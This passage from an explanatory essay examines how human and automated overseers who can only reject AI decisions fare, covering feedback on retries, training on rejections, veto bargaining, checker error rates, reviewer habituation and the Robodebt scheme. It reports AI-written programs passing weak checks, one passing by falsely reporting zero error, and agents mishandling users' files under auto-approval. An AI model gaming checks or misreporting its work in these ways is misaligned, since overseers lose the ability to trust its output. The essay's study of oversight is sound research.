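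*FC-SWE* (2026) found the opposite. On long software tasks, an agent fixed 11.6% of its failures with feedback and 13.7% with fresh attempts. A model trained specifically to recover from failures did better with feedback, fixing 19.0% compared with 17.0% with fresh attempts. But when that model saw only its failed code and not the test results, it fixed 15.7%, fewer than with fresh attempts. So the harm from seeing failed work is probably not limited to very small models, though for this model the test results more than made up for it.

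Models also differ in how readily they give up a failed approach. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) changed the environment of agents that work by typing commands so that their usual methods stopped working, then counted how often they repeated a failed method or tried a superficial variation on it. GPT-5.5 did so at least once in 10% of runs and Grok-4.20 in 41%. After one such repeat, the next step was another repeat 9% of the time for GPT-5.5 and 45% for Grok-4.20. GPT-5.4 mini repeated a failed approach in only 15% of runs, but after one repeat, its next step was another repeat half the time.

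### Which reasons help

*Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a model gains from different kinds of feedback. On one set of 30 tasks, a grader marked each answer against a list of requirements that the model couldn't see. Five models had up to five attempts at each task. The researchers took the requirements that the first attempt had missed and measured how many the best later attempt met.

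| What the model received before trying again | Missed requirements later met |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.5% |
| Its earlier answers and a notice that they had failed | 34.4% |
| A critique from a model that hadn't seen the requirements | 36.8% |
| A critique from a model that had seen them | 73.8% |

A written critique helped no more than a retry without one unless the critic knew the standard. An official who knows only that something looks wrong with a refusal may therefore achieve little by explaining why. But an official who knows the rule on loans and writes that the deposit does not count as income gives the model information it may not be able to work out from the file.

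Telling a model only that its work was rejected can be enough if the model can find the fault itself. On programming tasks, telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 only that its code had failed raised its success rate within five attempts by 17 to 26 points, compared with five fresh attempts. Yen and colleagues think the model could work out why the code had failed. For two weaker models, the same notice changed the result by at most 3.3 points. One of them, Qwen3 Coder Flash, resubmitted identical code in 48% of its revisions. On the tasks with hidden requirements, a notice raised the success rate by only one point on average across six models, presumably because a model can't discover an unstated requirement by reasoning better.

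Naming the general type of error doesn't seem to help much either. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) studied models that write programs to control robots. After each failure, the model received advice matched to the broad category of error. Advice for the wrong category worked about as well: the difference was 0.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6 points in one direction to 5 in the other. In an earlier round of the study, the model recovered 56% of failed tasks when it reflected on its own failure and 71% when it made a fresh attempt.

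Good reasons for a rejection help only if the model acts on them in its next attempt. Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 compare 842 revisions with the feedback that prompted them. It judged that 22% of the revisions addressed none of the points raised, 34% addressed some and 44% addressed all.

In one of the failures, GPT-5.2 played an adviser on side jobs, instructed to decline all other questions. When a user asked whether AI makes painting irrelevant, the model answered and then received feedback that it should have declined. Each revision repeated the same argument about painting and changed only the side job it recommended, from painting at live events to pet portraits and then to commissions. GPT-5.2 failed the same requirement five times. Gemini 3 Flash received the same kind of feedback on this task and passed on its fourth attempt.

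Many revisions that addressed every point in the feedback also failed, because they broke a requirement the earlier answer had met. This was most common on tasks with several requirements, and most benefit claims have several. So when a claim comes back with the loan treated correctly, the official has to check the rest of the decision again.

One way to limit this damage is to keep the part of the answer that was right. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters write their reasoning as separate steps. When an answer was wrong, the model looked for its first faulty step. The software deleted that step and everything after it, and the model continued from there. The paper reports a gain of 15% to 31%, and larger models located their errors more precisely.

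This procedure removes the failed text that small models tend to copy, and sampling lets the new continuation differ. A similar procedure could make rejection more useful in the woman's claim. The official could mark the step where the model adds the brother's deposit to her income. The software would keep the steps before it, delete the rest, and insert the official's finding that the deposit was a loan. The model would still have to finish the decision correctly, but without its mistaken calculation in front of it.

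## What changes when rejections are used to train the model

An overseer's reasons for rejecting a decision can improve the model's next attempt at the same claim, but the model starts the next claimant's case with a new context and the same weights. For a rejection to affect later cases, someone has to save it, collect it with others and use them to adjust the weights through training. The appeals official can seldom do that, so the model's operators or the company that built it must choose to.

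The training method depends on what the official recorded. A bare rejection provides only the model's output and a verdict on it. Training on verdicts is a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts cases, a checker scores each attempt, and the program adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. If the official also wrote out the right decision, the program can train the model to imitate it, which is called supervised fine-tuning. This works the same way whether the official edits the model's draft or writes the decision from scratch.

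### Three possible answers

Suppose the model gives wrong answer A to a claim 90% of the time, wrong answer B 9% of the time and right answer C 1% of the time. When the overseer rejects A, training removes it completely and scales up the other two in proportion. B now has 90% and C has 10%, so the model is still wrong nine times out of ten. The overseer has to reject B as well before only C is left, whereas an overseer who supplies a correction can name C the first time.

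Actual training changes the weights in small steps rather than deleting answers. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) shows that a penalty lowers the score of the token the model wrote and raises the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability. If A, B and C are single tokens, the first small step of penalizing A raises B's score nine times as much as C's. Both become more likely, but B's probability grows almost twice as fast in percentage terms, so penalizing A is slightly worse for C than the simple rescaling suggests.

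The penalty also gets weaker as the model approaches certainty. Zhu and colleagues count this as an advantage, because wrong answers contain plenty of ordinary grammar that training shouldn't disturb. But it also protects confident mistakes. By their formula, the penalty on an answer with a 99% probability is about a tenth of the penalty on one with 90%.

### When every attempt fails

A popular training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model make several attempts at each case. The checker gives each attempt a reward, here 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The program then works out each attempt's advantage:

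advantage = reward − average reward of the group

If one attempt in eight is right, the average is 0.125. The right attempt has an advantage of 0.875 and each wrong one has −0.125, so training makes the right answer more likely and the wrong ones less likely. (The usual version also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the size of the advantages but not their signs.)

If all eight attempts are wrong, every reward is 0, so the average and every advantage are also 0. The group then contributes nothing to the weight update, and the eight rejections don't make the model less likely to repeat the answer it gave all eight times.

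*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the chance that a group contains both right and wrong attempts, and so produces a signal. For G attempts that each succeed with probability p, it is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

If each attempt has a 1% chance of giving answer C, the chance that at least one of eight attempts does so is about 8%. Among the thousand benefit claims, a group of eight attempts is useful 57% of the time for an easy claim and 34% of the time for a hard one. The model therefore learns less often from the hard claims, which most need correcting.

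Groups in which every attempt fails can be very common, making up about 90% of groups at the start of training in one task with rare rewards (*Target Policy Optimization*, 2026). *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems that produce such groups and a model's performance, though weaker models would produce more of them anyway.

The failed attempts may still contain useful information. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes a group of eight failed attempts. Four reached their text limit without running any code, one stopped after a single failed call, and three settled on a faulty algorithm. A person reading them could give different advice about each problem, but the model learns nothing from any of them under the basic method.

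Several variants are meant to recover a training signal. The simplest gives every wrong attempt a fixed penalty, regardless of how the other attempts in its group did. This makes the failed answers less likely but gives the model no information about what should replace them.

Other variants add information. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* gives the model hints so that some attempts succeed. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) adds attempts guided by a rationale when all the ordinary attempts fail. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* shows a teacher model what went wrong, then uses that teacher to train the original model. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) describes methods in which a teacher rewrites failed attempts as correct solutions.

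In *Target Policy Optimization*, deleting the failed groups made GRPO substantially worse. When training makes several passes over the same batch, those groups can help keep the model close to its earlier behavior, which steadies training even though they don't indicate a right answer.

### How far rejections alone can take a model

Zhu and colleagues tested training on rejections alone. A 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, made eight attempts at each of 7,500 mathematics problems. One version of the training only penalized wrong attempts, and another only rewarded right ones. The researchers then measured how many new problems each trained model could solve in one attempt, and how many it could solve at least once in 256 attempts.

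| Training | MATH, one attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, one attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Wrong attempts only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Right attempts only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Both, using GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |

Penalties alone did almost as well as the full method on one attempt, and they preserved the model's ability to find an answer eventually. AIME has only 30 problems, so the differences in its last column amount to one to three problems. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) also found that, during one phase of training, each additional wrong example could improve accuracy ten times as much as an additional right one.

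This is good news for an overseer who can only reject, but the model in Zhu and colleagues' experiment could already solve 97% of the MATH problems within 256 attempts before training. Penalizing its mistakes made the model more likely to give right answers it could already produce, which Zhu and colleagues describe as refining existing knowledge.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that the same is true of reinforcement learning on verdicts in general. They compared models before and after such training on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better on one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both were allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts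 than its trained version did.

Lucky guesses could produce this pattern, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning by hand. They checked 25 problems, all from one set of school mathematics problems, that the original model solved less than 5% of the time. For 24 of them, at least one of its solutions was sound. They concluded that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model's existing solutions easier to find, while imitating a stronger model can add new ones.

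Replies published in 2026 dispute parts of this. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, followed problems that a model had failed 256 times. Ordinary reinforcement learning made some of them solvable but made a larger number of other problems unsolvable, so the model could solve fewer problems overall. They blame continued training on problems the model can already solve, which narrows its range of answers without making new problems solvable. When they trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, using a fixed penalty, the model solved more problems on the harder tests within 256 attempts than the original model did.

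So penalties can help even when every attempt fails. But a model with a 0.1% chance of success on each attempt would fail all 256 about 77% of the time, so some of these gains may come from answers the model could already produce, but only very rarely.

Other evidence is mixed. In *KARL* (2026), an agent trained to search for information did better in two attempts than the original model did in 16. That is a large practical gain, but Yue and colleagues often needed far more than 16 attempts before the original model caught up. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports their view, finding that reinforcement learning changed which outputs a model chose but did not reshape its internal representations of arithmetic errors.

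The clearest test is in *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026), which used a task simple enough to control what the models had learned. Qu taught three small models to rotate a five-digit string and, separately, to add three to its first digit. Each model could do either operation almost perfectly, but none solved any of 150 problems that combined them, even with 64 attempts per problem.

Reinforcement learning then failed to improve two of the models. The third model's success rate on a single attempt rose from 0% to 48%. According to its training records, it had succeeded by chance on 6 of 2,000 training problems, and those successes were apparently enough for it to learn from. For one of the other two models, 300 worked examples of combinations raised the success rate to 19%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 87%.

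Training on verdicts can therefore correct an error if the model sometimes produces the right answer during training, but it is a poor way to teach a rule that the model never applies. For example, rejecting the model's wrong decisions about loans from relatives may be enough if it occasionally gets one right. If it has never learned how the benefit rules treat loans, someone probably has to tell it.

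A decision with only two outcomes can hide this problem, because the verdicts can look better while the model still has the rule wrong. Penalizing enough refusals will make the model start to grant the claims, but it may do so by ignoring all deposits, including wages.

### Which corrections to supply

A few well-chosen corrections can improve a model a lot. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked for mathematics problems at the limit of a model's ability. They trained the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these and then used reinforcement learning, repeating the process for three rounds.

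Across five models, this training raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Counting each model separately, the original models had failed 538 problems. The new training made 226 of those solvable, but 38 problems that had been solvable no longer were. The method also selected harder problems for the reinforcement learning, so the gain may not come entirely from the teacher's solutions.

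The idea of correcting a model where it goes wrong is older than language models. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced a method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. In one test, a program learned to steer a kart in a racing game by imitating a human player. Recording more of the player's laps didn't help, because the laps were much alike and didn't show how to recover from the program's mistakes.

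In a task with many steps, one error can lead to situations the expert never met, where further errors are more likely. If a program errs at a rate ε in the expert's situations, its expected number of errors over T steps can be as high as T²ε. DAgger deals with this as follows:

1. Train the program on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the program drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
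4. Add the answers to the earlier data, retrain, and repeat from step 2.

After 15 rounds, with about 1,000 examples in each, the program no longer fell off the track. Under suitable assumptions, its expected errors grow in proportion to T, the number of steps in the task, instead of T².

An official who corrects a model's rejected decisions does something similar to the expert in DAgger, because the cases come from the model's own work. These corrections should be more useful for training than a file of exemplary decisions by experienced officials. But DAgger's expert labels every situation the program reaches, including those it handles well, while an appeals official sees mostly the cases that went wrong. Training on those alone can make the model much worse.

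### When good corrections do harm

In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to disprove false mathematical statements, which they made by removing one condition from university-level theorems. The model had to find a counterexample, a case that meets the remaining conditions but breaks the conclusion, and a program checked it. The model could also answer "NONE" to indicate that there was no counterexample.

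In the first stage of training, the model imitated correct counterexamples to 1,000 false statements. Its success rate at finding counterexamples rose from 30% to 35%, which could be chance. The researchers also gave it 347 true theorems, for which the right answer was that no counterexample exists. The original model recognized 27% of these as true, but after the imitation training it recognized none.

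The original model's low score came partly from running out of space before it reached an answer. When the researchers asked the model directly whether each theorem was true or false, it called only 2.6% of the true theorems false. After imitation, it called 70% of them false. Yet its score on a standard mathematics test rose from 13% to 55%, partly because it had learned the required answer format. An overseer who checked only that test would have thought the training had succeeded.

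Reinforcement learning reversed the damage. The researchers took the model that had learned by imitation and rewarded it only for correct counterexamples. Averaged over four runs, it then found counterexamples for 46% of false statements and recognized 66% of true theorems, although it had seen no true theorems in training.

The repair depended on how the program scored the attempts. A wrong counterexample and an answer of "NONE" both earned zero, so the model lost nothing by answering "NONE" when it was unsure. A second version gave partial credit to counterexamples that met some of the conditions and penalized "NONE". That model found slightly more counterexamples (49%) but recognized only 33% of true theorems, because partial credit had taught it to offer any counterexample rather than answer "NONE".

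The experiment used small models and one reinforcement learning method, so larger models may behave differently. But the collapse after imitation occurred in all four runs and also in Gemma-3-4B, a model from another family.

Each counterexample the model imitated was correct, but all of them came from false statements, so the model learned to produce a counterexample even when the statement was true. A benefits office could easily make the same mistake, because people appeal when the model wrongly refuses them, but hardly anyone appeals a payment they shouldn't have received. Nearly all the corrections would therefore change a refusal to a grant, and a model that imitated them might learn to grant everything.

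The obvious precaution is to mix in correct refusals and test the retrained model on claims it used to decide properly. Zouak and colleagues expect adding true theorems would have prevented the collapse, but they left the theorems out to study its cause.

Training on a balanced set of corrections can still affect how the model performs on other tasks. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) trained models on mathematics and tested them on six benchmarks in other subjects. Imitation lowered the average score by 4 to 8 points, even with the highest-quality solutions, while reinforcement learning left it essentially unchanged. If the model also handles tasks other than benefit claims, the office should retest those.

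Wrong corrections are a further danger, especially if the office saves time by using the model's accepted decisions as examples to imitate, because the model then learns from every false acceptance. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026), a mathematical analysis of systems that retrain on their own accepted outputs, shows how this can get worse. As the easy discoveries run out, new right answers become rarer, and a checker with a constant error rate can start to admit wrong answers faster than new right ones. Among the thousand claims, false acceptances also made up a larger share in the later rounds, so the office should be especially careful about training on decisions accepted after a retry.

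Retraining can also lock in whatever the overseer accepted first. In Avestimehr and colleagues' model, each round multiplies the advantage of accepted answers over others, until the system almost never produces some right answers it could find before. Keeping the system close to its original range of answers prevents this but doesn't add any answer that was missing from the start, which a person can do by working out the right decision and writing it down.

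## How an overseer who can only refuse comes to accept worse outcomes

An overseer who can only refuse will sometimes accept a decision they know is worse than the one they would have made, because refusing again would be even worse. They will also accept some wrong decisions by mistake, and every retry gives them another chance to make that mistake.

### Take it or leave it

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyzes what happens when one side writes every proposal and the other can only vote on it. One of its examples is school spending in Oregon, where a school board needed voters' approval to spend more than a legal limit that depended on what the district had spent in 1916. If the voters said no, spending fell back to that limit, which was zero in many districts.

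Suppose the voters want to spend $4 million, the board wants to spend $10 million, and a rejection leaves the schools with nothing. Suppose also that voters dislike a budget more the further it is from $4 million, in either direction. A budget of $8 million is then as bad for them as no budget, since each is $4 million from what they want. They will approve anything up to $8 million, so a board that knows this proposes $8 million and gets it. If the voters could write in their own figure, they would spend $4 million.

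The voters would vote down a $10 million budget, so the power to refuse protects them from it. But that power only guarantees that they end up no worse off than with no budget at all, and the board can take any benefit beyond that.

Refusing may also have a cost of its own, such as a late start to the school year while the board draws up another budget. If the voters want to spend v, the fallback is q (less than v), and they dislike the delay as much as being a further d from their ideal, the highest budget they will accept is

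2v − q + d

With v = 4, q = 0 and no harm from delay, the voters would accept up to $8 million. A delay as bad as $1 million raises that limit to $9 million, and one as bad as $2 million raises it to the full $10 million the board wants. A better fallback lowers the limit. If a rejection left the schools with $3 million, the voters would accept no more than $5 million.

Voters can therefore be better off if the board may raise some tax without asking them, because a rejection then no longer closes the schools. Romer and Rosenthal call this result seemingly perverse. For the same reason, they doubted a plan before Congress to review federal programs every five years, starting from a budget of zero. An agency whose work nobody wants to lose could use the threat of a zero budget to get more money.

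The appeals official faces a similar choice if the rules entitle the woman to $400 a month and the model awards her only $250. Refusing the award leaves her with nothing until the model decides again, and the next award may be no better. The official may reasonably accept the $250, knowing it is wrong, because the woman has rent to pay.

### A proposer with no aim

The school board proposes $8 million because it wants to spend more and knows how much the voters will tolerate. A model that decides benefit claims may have neither that goal nor any information about what the official overseeing it will tolerate. It can still lead the official to accept a bad outcome if its outputs are biased in one direction.

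Suppose a model draws up the school budget instead of the board. On each attempt it proposes $10 million with a probability of 50%, $8 million with 30%, $6 million with 15% and $4 million with 5%. The attempts are independent, the voters know these chances, and they eventually need a budget. Which budgets they should accept depends on how much each rejection hurts them.

| Each rejection is as bad as | Budgets worth accepting | Average budget accepted |
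|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $4 million | $4 million |
| $0.25 million | $4 or $6 million | $5.5 million |
| $1 million | $4, $6 or $8 million | $7 million |
| $2 million | Any | $8.5 million |

Voters who lose nothing by waiting can hold out for $4 million, though on average they will reject 19 budgets first. Once each rejection costs them as much as $2 million, they should accept the first budget offered. That outcome is close to what the board achieved by bargaining, although the model has no strategy.

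The board proposes a larger budget when the voters become desperate, whereas the model still produces a $4 million budget 5% of the time. But if the model never produces one, waiting is useless, and the model has no incentive to compromise, unlike a board that keeps losing votes.

### Can refusing draw out better offers?

Romer and Rosenthal considered a single vote and assumed that the board knew what the voters wanted. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2022) drops both assumptions. In its model, the proposer can keep making offers but doesn't know the other side's ideal outcome. The other side therefore has a reason to reject an acceptable offer in the hope of a better one.

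Refusing repeatedly can work very well for the vetoer. In one possible equilibrium (a set of strategies that neither side gains by abandoning), the proposer starts with a high proposal and lowers it quickly after each refusal. If both sides are patient and the vetoer's ideal is not extreme, the vetoer then ends up close to that ideal, so being able to refuse is nearly as good as being able to substitute its own choice.

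But the main result of Ali and colleagues is that, under certain conditions, there are also equilibria in which the proposer does about as well as if it could commit in advance to a plan of offers. The proposer does this by learning from refusals.

Suppose the board knows that the voters want either $4 million or $6 million. It first proposes slightly less than $2 million. Voters who want $4 million accept, because this is better than nothing and they expect the board to insist on $10 million if they refuse. Voters who want $6 million refuse, because they would rather have $10 million than the first offer. The board learns from the refusal that the voters want $6 million. It then insists on $10 million, and they accept because $10 million is closer to $6 million than zero is. If the board is more than 75% sure at the start that the voters want $6 million, this plan gets it a larger budget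 on average than proposing $8 million immediately.

Both equilibria depend on a proposer that infers something from a refusal. If a model retries without being shown the rejection, it can't infer anything, and the official who holds out gets only another random sample. Even if it is shown the rejection, it may infer the wrong thing, because a refusal without a reason doesn't indicate whether the award was too high or too low. An official who simply sends back the $250 award might get $150 next time.

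### How wrong decisions accumulate

So far we have assumed that the overseer knows how good each proposal is, but real overseers make mistakes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) describes a checker's mistakes with two rates. Completeness, c, is the chance that the checker accepts a right answer, and soundness, s, is the chance that it rejects a wrong one.

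If the model gets a case right with probability r on each attempt, an attempt can end the loop in one of two ways:

- the answer is right and the checker accepts it, with probability a = rc;
- the answer is wrong and the checker accepts it, with probability b = (1 − r)(1 − s).

Otherwise the case goes round again, with probability 1 − a − b. For the loop to end wrongly on attempt j, the checker must reject j − 1 answers and then accept a wrong one, which has probability (1 − a − b)^(j−1) × b. Adding this up over every possible j gives the chance that the case ends wrongly if retries continue until something passes:

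b / (a + b) = (1 − r)(1 − s) / [rc + (1 − r)(1 − s)]

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) derives the same formula. The formula does not include the number of attempts, so for a single case a decision accepted on the tenth attempt is exactly as likely to be wrong as one accepted on the first. Retrying makes the overseer more likely to accept an answer without making the accepted answer more reliable.

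According to *Odds Law* (2026), acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by c / (1 − s). Suppose the overseer of the 1,000 benefit claims accepts 95% of right decisions (c) and rejects 90% of wrong ones (s), which gives a multiplier of 9.5. On an easy claim, which the model gets right 90% of the time, the odds rise from 9 to 1 to 85.5 to 1. On a hard claim, which it gets right 5% of the time, they rise from 1 to 19 to only 1 to 2, so two thirds of the hard claims end with a wrong decision.

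The share of wrong decisions across all the claims does rise with the number of attempts, because the easy claims leave the loop early.

| Attempts allowed | Right decisions accepted | Wrong decisions accepted | Wrong share of those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 613 | 36 | 5.5% |
| 3 | 727 | 82 | 10.1% |
| 10 | 770 | 165 | 17.6% |
| No limit | 792 | 208 | 20.8% |

The second attempt is well worth making because it adds 93 right decisions and 25 wrong ones. The third adds 21 of each. The fourth adds 10 right decisions and 18 wrong ones, and the balance gets slightly worse after that.

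A better overseer would help, but it would have to be much better. Suppose it still accepts 95% of right decisions. For 95% of the decisions it accepts on hard claims to be right, it could accept only about one in 380 wrong decisions, instead of one in ten.

This assumes that the attempts at a claim are independent and that the overseer is equally likely to be fooled each time. If the model repeats a wrong decision word for word and the overseer reacts consistently, the overseer will reject it every time after the first rejection. The claim is then never settled, but the overseer doesn't accept the wrong decision. A model that finds new reasons to refuse the claim is more dangerous, because each new reason might persuade the overseer.

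### What the programming tests showed

Stroebl and colleagues tested the effect on short programming tasks. They used each task's original tests as the checker and a much larger set of tests to determine whether the program was correct. In one task, the program had to return the positive numbers in a list. A program that wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers passed the original tests, because the lists in those tests contained only whole numbers.

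Weaker models wrote more wrong programs that passed the tests. Some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries, because too many of their passing programs were wrong.

The researchers then gave a correct program a value of 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong program that passed. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared. With a large enough penalty, the best number was zero, so it was better not to use the model. They did not count computing time, so the limit came entirely from false acceptances.

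They also fitted a model that divides tasks into easy and hard to the results of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024. Llama solved 87% of easy tasks and 13% of hard ones on each attempt, and the tests caught 75% of wrong programs. By the formula, 16% of programs accepted on the first attempt would be wrong, compared with 28% of those accepted with unlimited retries. This fits *RetryRoute*'s findings on late passes in image editing.

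Current models would solve nearly all of these tasks on the first try, so the percentages are out of date. The same arithmetic applies to tasks that a current model often fails, if the checker still makes mistakes on them.

Adding more checkers may not help, because they can make the same mistakes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found that a third of wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight AI judges. A majority vote will pass nearly all of them. Iyengar proves that, when retries are plentiful, using a majority vote of several judges lowers the share of accepted answers that are right if it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones. Real AI judges met this condition on the mathematics problems, but not on a set of difficult science questions.

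### Checkers that reject too much

Making an overseer stricter to prevent false acceptances can lead to more of them if it becomes stricter only towards right decisions. If the overseer of the 1,000 claims accepted 50% of right decisions instead of 95%, and treated wrong ones as before, the share of claims decided wrongly with unlimited retries would rise from 20.8% to 25.3%. Each right decision it rejects gives the model another chance to produce a wrong one that passes.

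*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of strictness in checkers that models write themselves. The researchers gave 19 models the instructions for 222 tasks, such as fixing a program or handling a bank customer's request, and had them write a program for each task to check whether another agent had done it properly. They then ran these programs on nearly 5,000 solutions they had already classified as valid or invalid.

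The checkers rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions, depending on which model wrote them, but they accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. GPT-6-astra did best overall, with 95% of invalid solutions rejected and 67% of valid ones accepted.

These averages understate the problem for an overseer who can only send work back. In the records that Yin and colleagues analyzed, 88% to 96% of the wrongful rejections came from checkers that rejected every solution to their task. No retry can pass such a checker. For one banking task, GPT-6-astra wrote a list of permitted operations but left out a harmless query that the bank's rules allowed. The checker then rejected all nine valid solutions.

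The models had tested their checkers before submitting them, so the researchers examined 16 faulty checkers to find out why the tests had missed the faults. In eight cases, the model had only tried solutions that met its own mistaken requirement. In the other eight, it had never confirmed that any valid solution would pass. An overseer should therefore test whether its checker can accept a correct answer, and preferably several different ones, before blaming the model for failing.

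People who build checkers also tend to blame the model first. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, logged 28 defects in their own checking programs, all but one of which they had initially attributed to the model. Twenty-four of the defects rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work. These counts may understate false acceptances, because people are more likely to investigate a surprising failure than a pass.

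In one of the two false acceptances, the task was to simulate the flow of a fluid, and the checker relied on the submitted program's own report of its error. A 134-line program that simulated nothing could therefore pass by reporting zero error. An appeals official who checks a refusal against the model's summary of the bank records, instead of the records themselves, takes the same risk.

### When the checker believes the same mistake

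The formula treats the checker's errors as random, but a checker may share the false assumption that misled the model. *Verification Trap* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) created this situation by adding one misleading sentence to the descriptions of programming tasks, for example implying that a list was already sorted. The model wrote 64 programs for each task. A checker given the same description then wrote tests to choose among them, and a hidden set of tests showed whether the chosen program worked.

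With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on one set of tasks, the misleading sentence cut the share of tasks with a correct final choice from 86% to 72%. Part of the drop came from the checker, which chose a wrong program over an available correct one in 12% of tasks, up from 5%. It had written far fewer tests that contradicted the false statement, so programs that relied on the statement passed.

More work by the same checker hardly helped. In an experiment with a smaller model, the final choice was right on 77.0% of tasks. Extra tests from the same checker raised that to 78.0%, and adding more programs to choose from gave 76.7%. A separate check designed not to depend on the false statement raised it to 81.8%. The models are fairly small and the researchers planted the mistake, so the effect may differ in size in ordinary use.

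For example, if a benefits official has learned from the same faulty guidance that every deposit counts as income, a refusal of the woman's claim will look correct and the official will accept it at once. If the model grants her claim, the official may send the decision back until the model refuses it, so more retries make the wrong outcome more likely.

### Reviewers who get used to approving

A human overseer's soundness can also fall over time, and repeated checking adds to the strain. As *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* shows, a case needs 1 / (a + b) attempts on average before the checker accepts one. With unlimited retries, the overseer of the 1,000 claims would have to check about 2,900 decisions, 72% of them on hard claims. If fatigue led the overseer to accept 20% of wrong decisions instead of 10%, four fifths of the hard claims would end in wrong decisions, as would 25.6% of all claims.

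In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this among people who review code written by AI agents. They followed 400 reviewers through 11,429 reviews over seven months and compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half. The reviewers' approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews in which they requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Their average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first tenth of their reviews and the last.

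The code may have improved, which would justify more approvals. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, since the companies updated their agents during the period and the study didn't measure code quality directly. They think habit is more likely, partly because reviewers who approved more also commented less. But reviewers have less to write about code that needs no changes, so this evidence is weaker than it seems. A better reason to suspect habit is that approvals of human-written code didn't rise over the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The study therefore shows that people approved more AI code as they gained experience, but not that they missed more errors.

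Users' reports fit the less flattering explanation. Software developers interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar permission requests and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files. Users' review of the agent's actions contributed to 105 of these incidents. In 80 of the 105, the software had approved the action automatically, in some cases because users had turned off the prompts to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt didn't give enough information for a sensible choice. For instance, a request to run a setup script can look routine even though the script could contain any command. Since the reports cover only things that went wrong, they can't show how often review prevents harm.

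Approving a request ends the work on it, while refusing usually means having another one to read. This extra work gives a busy reviewer a reason to accept worse proposals, just as the late school opening gave the voters one.

Mitchell and colleagues cite research on anchoring that found people agree with an AI system's answer more often if they see it before forming their own. An overseer who only receives finished decisions always sees the system's answer first. The overseer also gets out of practice at making the decisions and loses some of the skill needed to notice a wrong one.

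## When single cases are corrected but the deciding system is not

An overseer can correct only the cases that reach them, even if they never tire and always know the right answer. Suppose the appeals official gains the power to substitute their own decision and grants the woman her unemployment support. The model still counts loans as income, so the next claimant whose brother lends her money has to appeal too.

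In hundreds of cases, a tribunal doubted or rejected the way Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated debts, but the government went on using the method for years.

### How averaging created debts

From about July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated process to look for social security recipients it had overpaid. What a person could receive depended on their income in each fortnight, which they reported at the time. Using a method known as income averaging, the program took the tax office's income totals for longer periods, spread each total evenly over its period, and compared the result with what the person had reported. Beach (2026), the judge who approved compensation for people affected by the scheme, describes the method in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*.

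Suppose a man earns A$1,200 a fortnight from July to December, then stops working to study. From January to June he receives a student benefit and truthfully reports that he is earning nothing. Australia's tax year starts in July, so he earns A$15,600 for the year, an average of A$600 over 26 fortnights.

| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | $1,200 | $0 |
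| Averaged earnings | $600 | $600 |
| On benefit? | No | Yes |

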